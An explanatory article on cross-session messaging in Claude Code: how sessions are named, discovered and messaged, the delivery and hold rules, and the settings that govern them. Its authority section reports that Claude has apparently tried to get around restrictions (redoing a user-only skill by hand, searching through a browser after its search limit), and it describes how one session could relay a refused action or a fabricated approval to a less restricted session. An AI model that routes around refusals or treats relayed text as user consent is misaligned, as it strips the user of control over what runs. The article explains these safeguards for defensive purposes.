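# Cross-session messaging in Claude Code: how it works, what limits it, and when to use it

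## What the August 2026 release added

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. It runs in a terminal, where programmers type commands, and in the VS Code editor and the Claude desktop app. The user describes a job in ordinary language, and Claude, Anthropic's language model, reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands until the job looks finished. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes this as a loop in which Claude gathers context, acts and checks the result. In practice the phases overlap. For example, Claude may search for a function, change it, run the tests, and search again because a test failed.

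A programmer can run several Claude Code sessions at once, each on its own task, but until August 2026 those sessions had no officially released way to exchange information. On 7 August, Anthropic released version 2.1.224 with cross-session messaging, which lets Claude in one session send a message to Claude in another of the same user's sessions.

### Sessions, context and permissions

A session is one conversation with Claude Code. Anthropic's *Claude Code cheatsheet* defines it as lasting from launch to exit, in one directory, with its own conversation history. Each session also has its own context, the text the model uses to produce its next output. The context contains the user's prompts, Claude's earlier replies and the contents of any files Claude has opened. Anything outside the context does not affect what Claude does next.

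A turn is the work Claude does between receiving an input and stopping to wait for the next one. A long turn can contain many tool calls, which are actions Claude takes through the program, such as running a command or editing a file. For each call, the model writes a request, Claude Code carries it out, and the result goes into the context. Sending a message is also a tool call in one session, and receiving it adds text to another session's context.

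The permission mode determines which actions need approval and who or what approves them. In Manual mode, which Anthropic called "default" until July 2026, the user approves any action the session's rules do not already allow. In auto mode, a classifier, which is a separate model that checks whether an action may go ahead, does most of the reviewing. Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026), a digest of that week's releases, announced auto mode as the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. The `bypassPermissions` mode skips the ordinary prompts. Two sessions running at the same time can therefore have quite different approval rules.

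### How two sessions drift apart

Suppose a programmer has two sessions open on one web application. Claude is tidying up the user profiles in one and building a payments API in the other. Each session has its own worktree, a separate working copy of the Git repository, so their edits do not collide.

Claude in the first session renames the database column `users.name` to `users.display_name`, updates every query in its own worktree and runs the tests, which pass. But Claude in the second session read the old table definition twenty minutes earlier. That definition is still in its context, and the files in its worktree still match it, so it keeps writing queries against `users.name`.

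If both worktrees use the same development database, the next payments test fails with an error about a missing column, and Claude starts looking for the fault in the payments code. If each worktree has its own database, nothing fails until somebody merges the two branches, and by then much more code relies on the old name.

Claude acted sensibly in both sessions, given the text it had. Some information carries over between sessions, chiefly through `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions for the project, but that file wouldn't normally mention a rename made twenty minutes ago. Sharing one copy of the repository helps only a little, because Claude has to reopen the changed file before the change can affect its work.

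### What people did before

The simplest remedy was for the programmer to copy context by hand between terminal windows. MacRumors' *Claude Code Adds Cross-Session Messaging on macOS* presented the new feature as an end to this copying. Copying works well enough once the programmer has noticed a conflict, but in the example of the renamed column, noticing it is most of the difficulty.

Shared files were the next improvement. Delante's *Cross-session messaging in Claude Code* (2026) describes setups in which one agent wrote to a file such as `notes.md` and the second had to poll it, reopening it periodically to check for changes. Each check uses a tool call and some context, usually to find nothing new, and a note written just after a check goes unread until the next one. Some developers built their own message buses, small programs that pass text between agents. These avoid some of the polling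 but are another program to maintain.

Claude Code already had two built-in ways of dividing up work. A subagent is a helper that runs inside one session. An agent team is a group of sessions that Claude starts and supervises as one coordinated job. According to Anthropic's glossary, subagents report only to their parent session, while teammates each have their own context, share a task list and can message one another. Teams are experimental, and users have to switch them on.

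Either arrangement could have prevented the trouble with the column if the programmer had set up the work that way from the start. But both begin with Claude creating the helpers, so neither works for two sessions that the programmer opened separately, perhaps hours apart, before anyone knew that both jobs would touch the same table.

### What shipped on 7 August

Anthropic's release notes (2026) describe the feature in one line: Claude Code sessions on macOS and Linux can message each other with a tool called `SendMessage` and discover each other with one called `ListAgents`. *Claude Code v2.1.224 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) counts it among 31 changes in the version.

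The user calls neither tool directly. Anthropic's launch digest gives the example of a renamed column, where the user asks Claude to tell the payments API session that `users.name` is now `users.display_name`. Claude finds the reachable sessions with `ListAgents`, picks the right one and sends the message with `SendMessage`. If the receiving session is in the middle of a turn, Claude reads the message there between two tool calls. If the session is idle, the message starts a new turn. Claude can also send a message unprompted when it sees that a change affects work elsewhere, which matters more when the programmer has not noticed the clash.

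The feature is on by default in any session that meets the version and platform requirements. It lets Claude in one session send a plain-text message, called a peer message, to Claude in another of the same user's sessions. According to Anthropic's documentation, conversation history and files cannot be sent. If a message names a file, the receiving Claude has to open it with its own tools and under its own session's permissions. A peer message also cannot approve anything on the user's behalf.

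Text-only delivery keeps the receiving context small, but Claude in the payments session learns only what Claude in the other session chose to write about the rename. A message that gives the new column name but omits that the migration has run on just one of two databases would leave the payments work at about as much risk as before.

Messages between sessions on the same machine travel over a local connection, not through Anthropic's servers. But the model runs on a server, either Anthropic's or a cloud provider's, so the text is generated there and is sent there again as part of the context when Claude in the other session reads it. MacRumors reported that such messages never reach Anthropic's servers, which is true only of their delivery.

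### What was new and what was not

`SendMessage` was at least several months old by the August release, though MacRumors also described it and `ListAgents` as new tools. On 31 March 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had accidentally exposed Claude Code's source code. According to *Inside Claude Code*, the exposure came from a file published with version 2.1.88, which let anyone reconstruct more than 512,000 lines of the code. *I Analyzed All 512,000 Lines of Claude Code's Leaked Source* (Vibehackers, 2026) found an unreleased "coordinator mode" in which Claude directs a set of worker agents and uses `SendMessage` to give an existing worker its next instruction.

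Signs of messaging between sessions also predate the August release. Claudekit's summary of version 2.1.162, which came out before July, lists a fix for "cross-session messaging (SendMessage)", which had been failing silently when the program's temporary directory was too deep in the file system. In late June Anthropic gave sessions readable default names, partly to make them easier to message. On 4 August, three days before the launch, its release notes said that auto mode's classifier would review messages to other agent sessions before they were sent. Some of the messaging system was evidently running before Anthropic announced it, though it is unclear how many users had access.

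The August release officially extended `SendMessage` to sessions that the user had started independently. Subagents and teams still use the tool, so an administrator who blocks it to stop messages between sessions blocks those uses as well. `ListAgents` let Claude find the independent sessions. The release also added the `crossSessionInbound` setting, which controls what a session does with messages from other sessions. Independent sessions do not share a task list as a team does, and the structured messages that teammates exchange stay within the team.

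### Where it works now

The launch-week coverage quickly went out of date. In *Claude Code now lets sessions talk to each other on macOS*, Mendes listed "replying across machines" among the main uses, and MacRumors wrote that messages between machines worked only as replies and that Windows users had no access. Both limits applied on 7 August, but the reply-only limit lasted one day.

Since 8 August, Claude has been able to start a conversation with one of the user's sessions on another machine. This requires Remote Control, the Claude Code feature that connects a session on one machine to the user's claude.ai account and other devices. Both sessions must be connected this way for one to find the other. The connection also lets Claude find cloud sessions, which the user starts from claude.ai and which run on a remote machine.

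Anthropic's own pages are inconsistent about when Windows support began. The documentation sets the minimum at version 2.1.234, but the release notes first announce Windows support on 21 August. Crosley, in *Cross-Session Messaging in Claude Code*, matches that entry to version 2.1.239, and Classmethod (2026) gives the same date for that version. Anthropic's weekly digest (2026) fits either version, since it lists Windows messaging among the combined changes in versions 2.1.234 to 2.1.239. Anthropic may have shipped the code in 2.1.234 and switched it on a few days later. Crosley advises treating 2.1.239 as the safe minimum, which up-to-date installations should already meet because the documentation now describes features from version 2.1.309.

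All of this applies to native Windows. WSL 2, which runs Linux inside Windows, counts as Linux and has supported messaging since the feature launched. A session inside WSL 2 and a native Windows session on the same computer still cannot message each other.

The last large gap affected organisations that get Claude through another company's cloud (Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex or Microsoft Foundry) and anyone who had turned off telemetry, the usage data that Claude Code sends to Anthropic. Crosley explains that messaging depended on feature flags, switches that Claude Code fetches from a server, and that privacy settings that stopped the fetching could remove messaging without warning. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.248 Major Updates* (2026) and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) both record that version 2.1.248 ended this dependence on 27 August for sessions on the same machine.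 Crosley's article, which describes a test on version 2.1.246 two days earlier, still lists messaging as unavailable on Bedrock and the other providers.

| Use | Minimum version | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same machine, on macOS, Linux or WSL 2 | 2.1.224 | 7 August |
| Starting a conversation with a session on another machine | 2.1.225 | 8 August |
| Native Windows | 2.1.234 in the documentation; 2.1.239 going by the release notes | 21 August (announcement) |
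| Same machine, on Bedrock, Vertex or Foundry, or with telemetry off | 2.1.248 | 27 August |

Customers who use Claude through Bedrock, Vertex or Foundry still have only part of the feature, because their sessions can find only other sessions on the same machine. The same limit applies to sessions that sign in to Anthropic with an API key (the credential that programs use in place of a personal login). Claude can find sessions on other machines or in the cloud only from a session signed in through claude.ai.

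## Finding another session and sending it a message

Messaging is simplest between two sessions on the same machine. In the renamed-column example, the session that made the change (the migration session) has to notify the payments session. Claude handles most of the steps, and the programmer mainly has to give the sessions recognisable names and say what the receiving session needs to know.

### Naming the sessions

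A session's name is also its address. According to Anthropic's *Manage sessions*, an unnamed interactive session gets a default name made from its working directory and a two-character suffix, such as `my-app-3f`. Hoppe (2026), in *Zuruf zwischen Terminals*, a German article on using the feature, finds these defaults fairly useless and advises naming parallel sessions early. Claude can see from a default name where a session is running but not what it is for, and the default names of two sessions started in the same folder differ only in the suffix.

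The programmer can choose a name at launch with `claude --name migration`, or change it later by typing `/rename payments-api` in the session. Claude Code then updates the record that other sessions use to look up the name. If the update fails, Claude Code warns the programmer that those sessions may still show the old name.

Claude Code also gives most unnamed sessions a generated title, a short summary of the first prompt, for reopening a saved conversation. The default name instead identifies a running session in listings, and `claude --resume` does not accept it. Hoppe writes that a session renames itself after a plan when the user accepts Claude's proposal, but Anthropic calls the result a generated title, which may not be the name that other sessions use. Setting a name with `/rename` avoids this uncertainty.

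Crosley describes a rule from version 2.1.232 for handling duplicate session names. Under this rule, the session that already has the name keeps it, and the other session gets a variant with two extra words, such as `auth-refactor-graceful-unicorn`. Claude Code does not check default names, or names given at launch to background and headless sessions, and it cannot rename a session running an older version. Anthropic had dropped the rule from its messaging documentation by November, so the rule may have changed since.

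If only one live session has a given name, Claude addresses the message with the name alone. If several share the name, or if Claude Code could not check everywhere the user's sessions might be running, Claude adds a short identifier to each row of its list and uses that as the address. Real listings seem to include the identifier more often than this suggests. Ishikawa saw an ID beside each session's name on launch day, and the rows Crosley recorded in August also had one.

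### Listing what Claude can reach

Claude looks up the recipient itself, so the programmer doesn't have to. Typing `/list-agents` (or its alias, `/peers`) once is still useful for seeing which names are in use. Since version 2.1.239, the first line of the output has given the current session's own name, which other sessions use to reach it. If Claude sends a message to its own session's name, Claude Code rejects it and reports that the target is the current session.

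When Crosley ran the command on 25 August, the output began "This session is blakecrosley-com-76 [04e18a]" and went on to list eleven other sessions. One row read:

```text
resumegeni-25 [10d770] · interactive · idle · started 21h ago
```

The six characters in brackets are the identifier, and the kind of session, its current state and its age follow. Other rows showed the state as `busy` or `shell`, and a separate block listed the session's own subagents. The command also lists teammates if the session has an agent team, and sessions on other machines or in the cloud if Remote Control is connected.

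While a session is connected to Remote Control, `/list-agents` leaves out the working directories of local sessions and any session name that Claude Code cannot attribute to a person. Some rows then read only `(unnamed session)`. According to *Message your other Claude Code sessions*, Claude still sees the missing details when it looks for a recipient, so messages can still go through. Typing `/rename` and an unused name in an unnamed session makes its name appear in the list.

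### How sessions discover each other

Each session registers itself in files on disk. When Claude lists or messages the user's local sessions, Claude Code reads those files to find out which sessions exist. Two sessions can therefore reach each other only if both can read the same files.

The notes for *cc-peer*, a third-party tool for messaging sessions over a network, place these records in `~/.claude/sessions/`. Each record includes the path of that session's inbox socket, the local endpoint where its messages arrive. The tool's developers worked this out by inspecting Claude Code version 2.1.263, and they warn that the format is undocumented and could change in any release. With two sessions running on launch day, Ishikawa found two socket files in `/tmp/cc-socks/`.

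A session needs a working socket as well as a record to be reachable, and *cc-peer* treats a running session without a socket as unreachable. The sessions do not need to share a project. Ishikawa started the two test sessions in different project directories, and they exchanged messages normally. Separate worktrees, like those in the column example, do not prevent messaging either.

Two sessions in the same container can exchange messages, but a session inside a container cannot exchange them with one outside it. The container has its own filesystem, so each session writes its record where the other cannot find it. For example, if the programmer runs the payments session in a development container and the migration session directly on the laptop, neither can message the other, even if both work on the same source code through a shared folder.

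The same rule partly explains why a native Windows session and one inside WSL 2 cannot connect. Anthropic says they register under different home directories and listen on different kinds of endpoint. Making the files visible to both would fix only the first problem. The simplest fix is to start both sessions natively in Windows or both inside WSL 2. A session also accepts local messages only from sessions running under the same operating system user account.

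### Asking Claude to send the message

With both sessions named and reachable, the programmer types a request into the migration session:

```text
Let payments-api know about the column rename, and say which databases have it
```

A request can be less specific than this one. One of Anthropic's examples, "Explain what we just did to the session working on the payments API", leaves Claude to decide what the other session needs to know. That may be fine for a simple rename, but if a particular fact matters, it is safer to ask for it, as the request above does with the databases.

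You can identify the recipient by description as well as by name. Anthropic also suggests "Ask the session running in my other terminal whether the migration finished", which is clear enough when there is only one other terminal. With eleven other sessions, as on Crosley's machine, Claude would have to guess or ask.

An @-mention identifies a session more exactly. The programmer types `@` and the first letters of the session's name, then picks it from the suggestions. Claude Code puts something like `@payments-api` into the prompt and tells Claude which session it refers to, so Claude does not need to list the sessions first. Mentions require version 2.1.232. A name containing a space needs double quotes, as in `@"release notes"`. Sessions on other machines appear among the suggestions only after Claude has listed or messaged them. If a mention typed by hand matches more than one live session,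 Claude asks which one to use.

Mentions may be less reliable than the documentation implies. Hoppe reports that they hardly ever worked for him and recommends plain words, which worked reliably. Claude also sometimes told him that it could not message another session, and he suggests naming the `ListAgents` and `SendMessage` tools in the request when this happens. He gives no version number and does not say how the mentions failed, so the problem may have been specific to his setup or may no longer occur. Plain words are still a sensible first choice because they need no special syntax and Claude can usually work out the recipient from a descriptive name.

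In the simplest and clearest published test of a full exchange, Ishikawa named two sessions `session-a` and `session-b` and asked Claude in the first to list the others with `ListAgents`. Ishikawa then had it send a test message asking for the reply "ACK", which appeared in the second terminal. The test confirmed that messages arrive, but because the prompts specified the tools, the recipient and the wording, it could not show whether Claude chooses the right session or writes a useful message by itself.

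In the migration example, Claude's wording would vary from one attempt to the next, but the message might read:

```text
users.name is now users.display_name
The migration has run on the shared development database but not on staging.
The code changes are on the branch profile-cleanup and are not in main yet.
```

The migration session shows the `SendMessage` call and its result. A successful result means that the message has left the session, but Claude in the payments session may not have read it yet. The receiving session can also hold or refuse the message under its own settings. Before the official launch, Claude Code could report "Message sent" when it had failed to write to the recipient's inbox. Ishikawa's summary of version 2.1.224 includes a fix for this fault.

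### When the other Claude reads it

If the payments session is idle, Claude should start on the message almost at once. In a *cc-peer* test, two sessions that had been running for 4 and 144 hours picked up messages about three seconds after they were posted. A script sent those messages, and the sessions were set to accept messages without asking, but the messages arrived through the same kind of local inbox. A delivered message counts towards the user's usage limits like a typed prompt, so telling an idle session something it doesn't need to know uses up a little of the user's allowance.

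In a busy session, the message waits for the current tool call to finish. The delay is barely noticeable for a file edit, but it can be up to twenty minutes for a test suite that takes that long to run. In the example, Claude might start the payments tests just before the message arrives. The tests then fail because the database no longer has a `users.name` column, and Claude reads the explanation right after the error. It has wasted one test run, but it doesn't have to look for a fault in the payments code.

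A change on 3 November shortens this wait for some recipients. According to Anthropic's release notes, a message to a "running background agent" now arrives earlier because the agent's current command moves to the background and keeps running there. Claude can then read the message while the tests are still running, and may start acting on it before it knows their results.

It is unclear how widely this change applies. Anthropic uses "background agent" for both subagents and sessions without a terminal attached, and the release note does not mention ordinary sessions. The documentation contains only a hint. In September, Anthropic said that an arriving message never interrupted a running tool. By November it had removed that assurance but kept the rule that Claude reads messages between tool calls. The safest assumption is that a payments session open in its own terminal still finishes its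 current command before reading a message. Under either rule, an arriving message does not stop a running command.

### What the receiving session shows

In the payments terminal, the message appears as a dim line in the conversation:

```text
› Message from @migration: users.name is now users.display_name (ctrl+o to expand)
```

Claude Code has shortened messages to a one-line preview like this since version 2.1.247, released on 26 August. Before that it printed them in full. Pressing `Ctrl+O` opens the transcript viewer, which shows the full text. In fullscreen mode the programmer can click the preview instead, and a session started with `--verbose` still prints messages in full.

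The preview affects only what the programmer sees. Claude always reads the full message, including the warning about staging, which the preview in this example leaves out. If the programmer is watching several sessions, it helps to ask Claude to put the most important fact in the first line.

A busy session may not show the preview immediately, so a missing preview during a long test run is no reason to send the message again. At launch, Anthropic said the "Message from" row appeared once Claude had read the message. Since version 2.1.309, the programmer can check on an unread message by pressing `Ctrl+O` and scrolling to the end of the transcript, where Anthropic says it appears under "Waiting to be delivered".

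Claude also receives the sender's name and, for a message from the same machine, a reply address. It can use `SendMessage` to ask the migration session a question, such as when staging will get the new column. The answer comes back the same way, so the programmer doesn't have to copy it between terminals.

A message from a subagent arrives under the name of the subagent's session, with the subagent identified in the text. Any reply goes to that session's main conversation, not directly to the subagent. Since 27 August, the `SendMessage` result has included a reminder of this for the subagent.

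### Why a mentioned file does not come with the message

Typing `@` before a file's path attaches the file in an ordinary prompt, but not in a message from another session. If Claude in the migration session writes `@db/schema.sql`, Claude in the payments session sees only that text, not the file's contents. It can open the file with its own tools if its permissions allow it.

According to Anthropic, before version 2.1.251, mentioning a file in a message that started a new turn attached the file in the receiving session. Mentions no longer attach files, so a sender cannot load a large or private file into another session's context just by naming it.

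Because the sessions use separate worktrees, Claude in the payments session would open its own copy of `db/schema.sql`, which still describes the old column and would seem to contradict the message. The sample message avoids this problem by naming the branch with the new code. A full path to the file in the migration worktree would also work. Claude can then check the new definition, search the payments code for `users.name` and update the queries.

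### Asking for a notice when a session goes idle

Suppose the rename is done, but Claude in the migration session is now copying old data into a new table, and the payments tests need that data. The programmer could keep checking the other terminal, or have Claude ask the migration session every few minutes whether the copying has finished, which would use tokens in both sessions each time.

Version 2.1.236 added a more efficient way to wait. The programmer can type a request in the payments session, such as Anthropic's example, "Tell me when the migration session finishes what it's working on". Claude then calls `SendMessage` with the `notify_when_idle` option, which requests one notice when the migration session next goes idle or exits. Both sessions must be on the same machine and run version 2.1.236 or later.

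Claude can send this request with or without an ordinary message. Without one, the request uses no tokens in the migration session, because Claude Code handles it without starting a turn there, and the notice comes back at once if that session is already idle. If there is a message, Claude Code delivers it first, which uses tokens, and sends the notice later.

The migration terminal shows a line saying that another process has requested a notice when the session is next idle. When the notice arrives, the payments terminal shows a line with the migration session's name, sometimes with the time its turn ended and a one-line status. If the payments session is idle by then, the notice starts a new turn there, and Claude can go straight on to the tests. That turn uses tokens as normal.

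Claude Code sends the notice only once. If the programmer gives the migration session more work afterwards, Claude in the payments session has to ask again to be notified when that work ends. If no notice comes within 12 hours, Claude Code drops the request and tells Claude, so it doesn't keep waiting. Either session's settings for incoming messages can also block or shorten the notice.

Only Claude in a session's main conversation can ask for a notice, and only about another local session. If Claude attaches the request to a message for a subagent, a teammate or a session on another machine, Claude Code refuses the entire call and doesn't deliver the message. Claude then has to send the message again without the request.

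For this feature, Anthropic defines an idle session as one that has finished a turn and has nothing queued, so an idle session may not have finished its job. Claude may have completed the data copy, stopped at an error to ask the programmer what to do, or started the copy as a background command and ended its turn before the copy finished. The one-line status may show which happened. If it doesn't, Claude in the payments session should check that the data is there, or ask the migration session, before running the tests.

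## What a message can make the receiving session do

A peer message can inform Claude in the receiving session, but it can't authorise anything there. When Claude in the migration session writes that `users.name` is now `users.display_name`, Claude in the payments session may believe the message, check it and rewrite its queries. If the rewrite needs approval, that approval must still come from the user, the session's permission rules or, in auto mode, the classifier.

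Messages don't carry the user's approval, which matters when the two sessions have different permissions. Suppose the user lets Claude run any test in the payments session but wants to approve every command that changes a database. If messages carried approval, Claude in the migration session could approve those commands instead, and the only sign might be a one-line preview in a terminal nobody was watching.

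Claude Code tells the receiving Claude that each message comes from another session and that the user didn't write it. Anthropic's documentation lists what such a message can't do. The program enforces some of these limits, while others depend on Claude following its instructions.

### Limits the program enforces

A message from another session can't answer a permission prompt. Suppose Claude in the payments session wants to reset the test database, and Claude Code is showing the user a permission prompt. If the migration session sends the message "Yes, go ahead with the reset," the prompt stays on the screen.

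Slash commands in a message don't run either. Typing `/compact` makes Claude Code summarise the conversation to free up context, but in a peer message it is treated as plain text. A shell command in a message, such as `npm run migrate`, runs only if Claude decides to run it, as an ordinary tool call subject to the session's usual checks.

Those checks apply in full to requests from another session. If Claude normally needs the user's approval to edit a file, the user still sees the prompt, and a rule that denies a command still blocks it.

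These limits work even if Claude misreads the message or is convinced by it, because the program applies them to the action. But they only cover what passes through the program, and Claude also asks for consent in plain conversation. It might end a turn with "Shall I delete the old table as well?", and a message might then arrive saying that the user has agreed. The program has no open prompt to protect, so Claude has to notice that the answer came from another session. If Claude misses this, the deletion still has to pass the session's permission checks, but a session that bypasses permissions has hardly any.

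### Limits that depend on Claude

In the receiving session, Claude has instructions not to change configuration, including permission settings and `CLAUDE.md`, at another session's request. A new permission rule could let later actions run without a permission prompt, and a new line in `CLAUDE.md` would reach every future session in the project. Either change would indirectly give the message authority it isn't supposed to have.

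On the sending side, Claude has instructions not to use another session to get around a refusal. If the user won't let the migration session drop a column, Claude shouldn't ask the payments session to drop it. The same goes for anything the sending session's settings would block. Claude is supposed to take that work back to the user.

Both limits are weaker than the enforced ones because they are only instructions in the model's context. Claude usually follows them, but no code blocks the action when it doesn't. Following them also takes judgement, because Claude has to recognise that "tidy up the unused columns" may be the refused action in other words, while trying to finish a job that the refusal has made harder.

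Anthropic's release notes suggest that Claude has sometimes tried to get around restrictions. On 4 August, the company reworded the refusal Claude sees when it tries to start a skill (a packaged set of instructions) reserved for the user. The new wording tells Claude to ask the user to run the skill and not to reproduce its steps by hand. On 21 October, Anthropic changed the notice Claude gets when it has used up its web searches, adding an instruction not to search through a browser instead. Claude could also try to get around a restriction by messaging a session with looser permissions.

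The instructions also change between versions. One release included an instruction that a denial in auto mode covered the outcome as well as the exact command. Anthropic withdrew that wording on 7 October without giving a reason. Most users could not have noticed either change.

The program helps enforce the rule about configuration. According to a release note of 30 October, Claude's file tools ask before editing the user's settings files. But the user can answer a permission prompt by allowing edits anywhere in the project's `.claude` folder for the rest of the session, and the note doesn't mention `CLAUDE.md`. It therefore isn't safe to assume that a message will never lead Claude to change the user's settings.

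### How Anthropic arrived at the rule

The authority rule predates the official launch. On 6 June 2026, Anthropic announced that messages relayed from other Claude sessions through `SendMessage` "no longer carry user authority". Receiving sessions would refuse relayed permission requests, and auto mode would block them. The wording implies that, until then, Claude could treat a relayed message much like one the user had typed.

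On 1 July, subagents began to treat messages from the parent agent that launched them as normal direction for their task. They need this because the parent assigns their work. But according to the release note, an agent's message still never counts as the user's approval. The parent can tell a subagent to clean up the test data, but if deleting the files needs the user's consent, the parent can't supply it.

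Anthropic found that Claude could also confuse who had written a piece of text within a single session. When a background task finishes, Claude Code adds a notification to the conversation, and since 8 July these notifications have included an explicit statement that no human input has occurred. The stated purpose was to stop Claude acting on fabricated approvals in the transcript. In September, Claude Code also began indenting a subagent's results under a header, so that Claude couldn't mistake anything in them for the session's own instructions.

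Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave, states the same principle more generally. The January 2026 version says that when an agent passes on an approval it had no authority to give, Claude should treat it as a report that somebody approved, not as an approval. It also says that authority to approve can't expand as agents delegate work to one another, and that Claude should check consequential approvals against other information, particularly before doing anything harmful or irreversible.

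The migration session might send the message "The user has approved dropping `users.name`". Even if that is true, the user may have approved it for only one database, after seeing a backup that Claude in the payments session doesn't know about. Claude can use the message as a reason to ask the user, who can then answer in the payments terminal.

### Which messages get through by default

Before Claude reads a message, Claude Code decides whether to deliver it. By default, the decision depends on the permission modes of the two sessions.

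For this purpose, a session is either bypassing or prompting. A bypassing session runs with permission prompts switched off. Every other session counts as prompting, even if it doesn't prompt for every action. That includes sessions in `acceptEdits` mode, where Claude can edit project files without asking, `dontAsk` mode, where Claude Code denies anything the rules don't already allow, and auto mode, where the user may go for hours without seeing a prompt.

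| Sending session | Receiving session | Default result | What the hold guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Prompting | Delivered | No hold |
| Bypassing | Prompting | Held for the user | Text from an unchecked session influencing one that the user expects to be checked |
| Prompting | Bypassing | Held for the user | A restricted session getting work done by an unrestricted one |
| Bypassing | Bypassing | Delivered | No hold |

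The hold on messages from a prompting session to a bypassing one is the easier to justify. Suppose the migration session is in Manual mode, the payments session is bypassing prompts, and the user has just refused to let Claude drop a column in the migration session. If Claude ignored its instructions and asked the payments session to do it, the command could run there without a prompt. The hold shows the user the request first, so it partly enforces the instruction not to use another session to get round a refusal. An innocent message can also cause trouble, since Claude in the payments session might act at once on a request that the sender expected somebody to check.

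In the opposite direction, when a bypassing session messages a prompting one, the reason for a hold is less obvious because the receiving session still has its own checks. The hold probably exists because those checks cover one action at a time. The bypassing session may have read files, web pages and command output for hours without anyone approving its actions, and its message can contain conclusions drawn from all of it. Once Claude in the prompting session accepts a wrong conclusion, each edit that follows may look reasonable in its own permission prompt. The hold lets the user see where the conclusion came from before Claude relies on it.

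Two bypassing sessions can exchange messages without the user's approval. Neither gains any permission from the other, and the user has already chosen to run both without prompts. This is still the least supervised of the four combinations, because the user doesn't approve the message and neither session has an auto mode classifier. Claude Code keeps a few checks on drastic commands such as `rm -rf ~`, but most actions that follow from the message will run.

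The rule relies on the sending session to state its class. A prompting session holds a message for approval only if the sender identifies itself as bypassing, and a bypassing session delivers a message without approval only if the sender does the same. If the sender states no class, as can happen with a script, the message goes straight to Claude in a prompting session but waits for approval in a bypassing one.

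#### Plan mode

Plan mode, in which Claude is supposed to study the code and propose a plan before changing anything, usually counts as prompting. But in an interactive terminal session where bypass permissions are available, Anthropic classes it as bypassing.

According to a release note of 14 October, Claude Code now shows a one-time warning that plan mode won't ask before most edits or commands if bypass is available. This helps explain the classification, which is based on what the program would stop, because it would stop very little in such a session.

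This can surprise a user who switches to plan mode to be careful. Suppose both sessions are in auto mode and the migration session was started with bypass available. Its messages reach the payments session without approval. If the user then puts the migration session into plan mode, Claude Code starts holding the migration session's messages in the payments session, and the replies as well.

#### The launch description

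The release note of 7 August gave a simpler rule, that Claude Code held messages to bypassing sessions and delivered all others. The current rule, shown in the table, differs in two of the four cases. It holds a message from a bypassing session to a prompting one, which the simpler rule would deliver, and it delivers a message between two bypassing sessions, which the simpler rule would hold. Anthropic may have changed the behaviour after launch, or may just have shortened the description in the release note. By September its documentation gave the four cases as they stand now.

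### What happens to a held message

When the default rule holds a message in an interactive terminal session, Claude Code opens a dialog there with the sender's name and a preview of the text. Approving the message delivers it, but doesn't approve later messages from the same sender or anything the message asks for. If the payments session normally prompts the user before running a migration, it will still do so after the user approves a message requesting one.

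Claude Code drops the message if the user denies it or closes the dialog. If the user does nothing for five minutes, Claude Code closes the dialog and drops the message. The `dialogExpiry` setting changes this deadline. A user who leaves a bypassing session open and doesn't return before the deadline can miss a warning, while Claude keeps working from the old table definition.

If a background session has no terminal attached, Claude Code leaves the dialog open past the deadline, because nobody could have seen it. Once the user attaches a terminal, they get a full new period to answer. The VS Code extension and the desktop app can't show the dialog, so Claude Code holds the message until the same deadline, and the user can release it only by changing the mode or the settings. Headless sessions have a similar problem.

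A change of permission mode can release waiting messages in a terminal session too. Suppose the payments session is bypassing permissions and has three messages waiting from the migration session, which is in auto mode. If the user switches the payments session to auto mode, both sessions count as prompting. Claude Code then applies the rule again, delivers all three messages and shows a notice. The user hasn't approved each message individually, so it is worth reading the previews before switching.

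Claude Code can hold up to 100 messages for a session, after which it drops the oldest whenever another arrives. Few people will reach that limit within a five-minute deadline, but it matters more if the user has removed the deadline or told the session to hold everything.

According to Anthropic's September documentation, an interactive sending session on the same machine shows a notice when the receiving session holds a message, and another when the receiving session delivers or denies it or the message expires.

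### Choosing accept, hold or refuse

The `crossSessionInbound` setting replaces the default rule with a fixed policy for all incoming peer messages. With `accept`, Claude Code delivers every message, regardless of permission modes. With `refuse`, it drops them all. With `hold`, it shows a notice for each message but does not pass the message to Claude.

The user can choose a value in the `/config` panel, under "Messages from your other sessions", if the version is 2.1.232 or later. Claude Code saves the choice in the user's own settings, where it applies to every session. It is also possible to write it into a settings file directly:

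```json
{
  "crossSessionInbound": "hold"
}
```

Messages held by an explicit `hold` never expire. Claude Code delivers them only when an `accept` later applies, and then it delivers all of them. It doesn't ask the user about each message, because the approval dialog is part of the default rule. An explicit `hold` suits someone who wants Claude to finish delicate work undisturbed and then catch up, but it is less useful for choosing which messages to deliver.

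`accept` matters most in a bypassing session, because it stops the session from holding messages from prompting sessions. Any of the user's sessions can then start work there without anyone's approval. In a prompting session, `accept` changes only what happens to messages from bypassing senders. All the enforced limits on what a message can do still apply.

With `refuse`, Claude Code tells the sender that the other session isn't accepting messages, and tells the sender's Claude not to wait or try again. Before 20 August, Claude Code reported refused messages to the sender as successful. If a new setting makes `refuse` apply while messages are waiting, Claude Code drops them all and reports the refusal to every sender it can reach.

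These values also affect requests to be notified when another session goes idle. If the migration session has `hold`, the payments session gets the notice without the one-line status. If the payments session has `hold`, the notice appears in its transcript for the user, but Claude doesn't receive it. If either session has `refuse`, no notice arrives.

#### When several settings disagree

Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* gives the general order in which sources for a setting's value take precedence, strongest first: managed settings from an organisation, the `--settings` option at launch, the user's local settings for the project, the project's shared settings, and the user's own general settings. `crossSessionInbound` follows this order except for the value `refuse`.

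A `refuse` in either kind of project settings overrides every other source, even managed settings. A `refuse` in the user's general settings applies unless managed settings or the `--settings` option supply a value. Some examples:

- The user's general settings have `accept` and the project's shared file has `refuse`. The session refuses messages.
- The user's general settings have `refuse`, and the user starts one session with `accept` through `--settings`. That session accepts messages, provided that no project file refuses them and managed settings don't set a different value.
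- The user's general settings have `refuse` and the project's shared file has `accept`. The session refuses messages.

A repository can therefore close a session to messages, but it can't reopen one the user has closed. This is sensible because anyone who can commit to the repository can edit its shared settings. Organisations can impose wider restrictions through managed settings.

### The review before a message leaves

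`crossSessionInbound` controls only incoming messages. Since 4 August, auto mode's classifier has checked each outgoing message to another session before Claude Code sends it. This check may catch behavior that Claude is otherwise only instructed to avoid, such as asking another session to take an action that was refused in its own.

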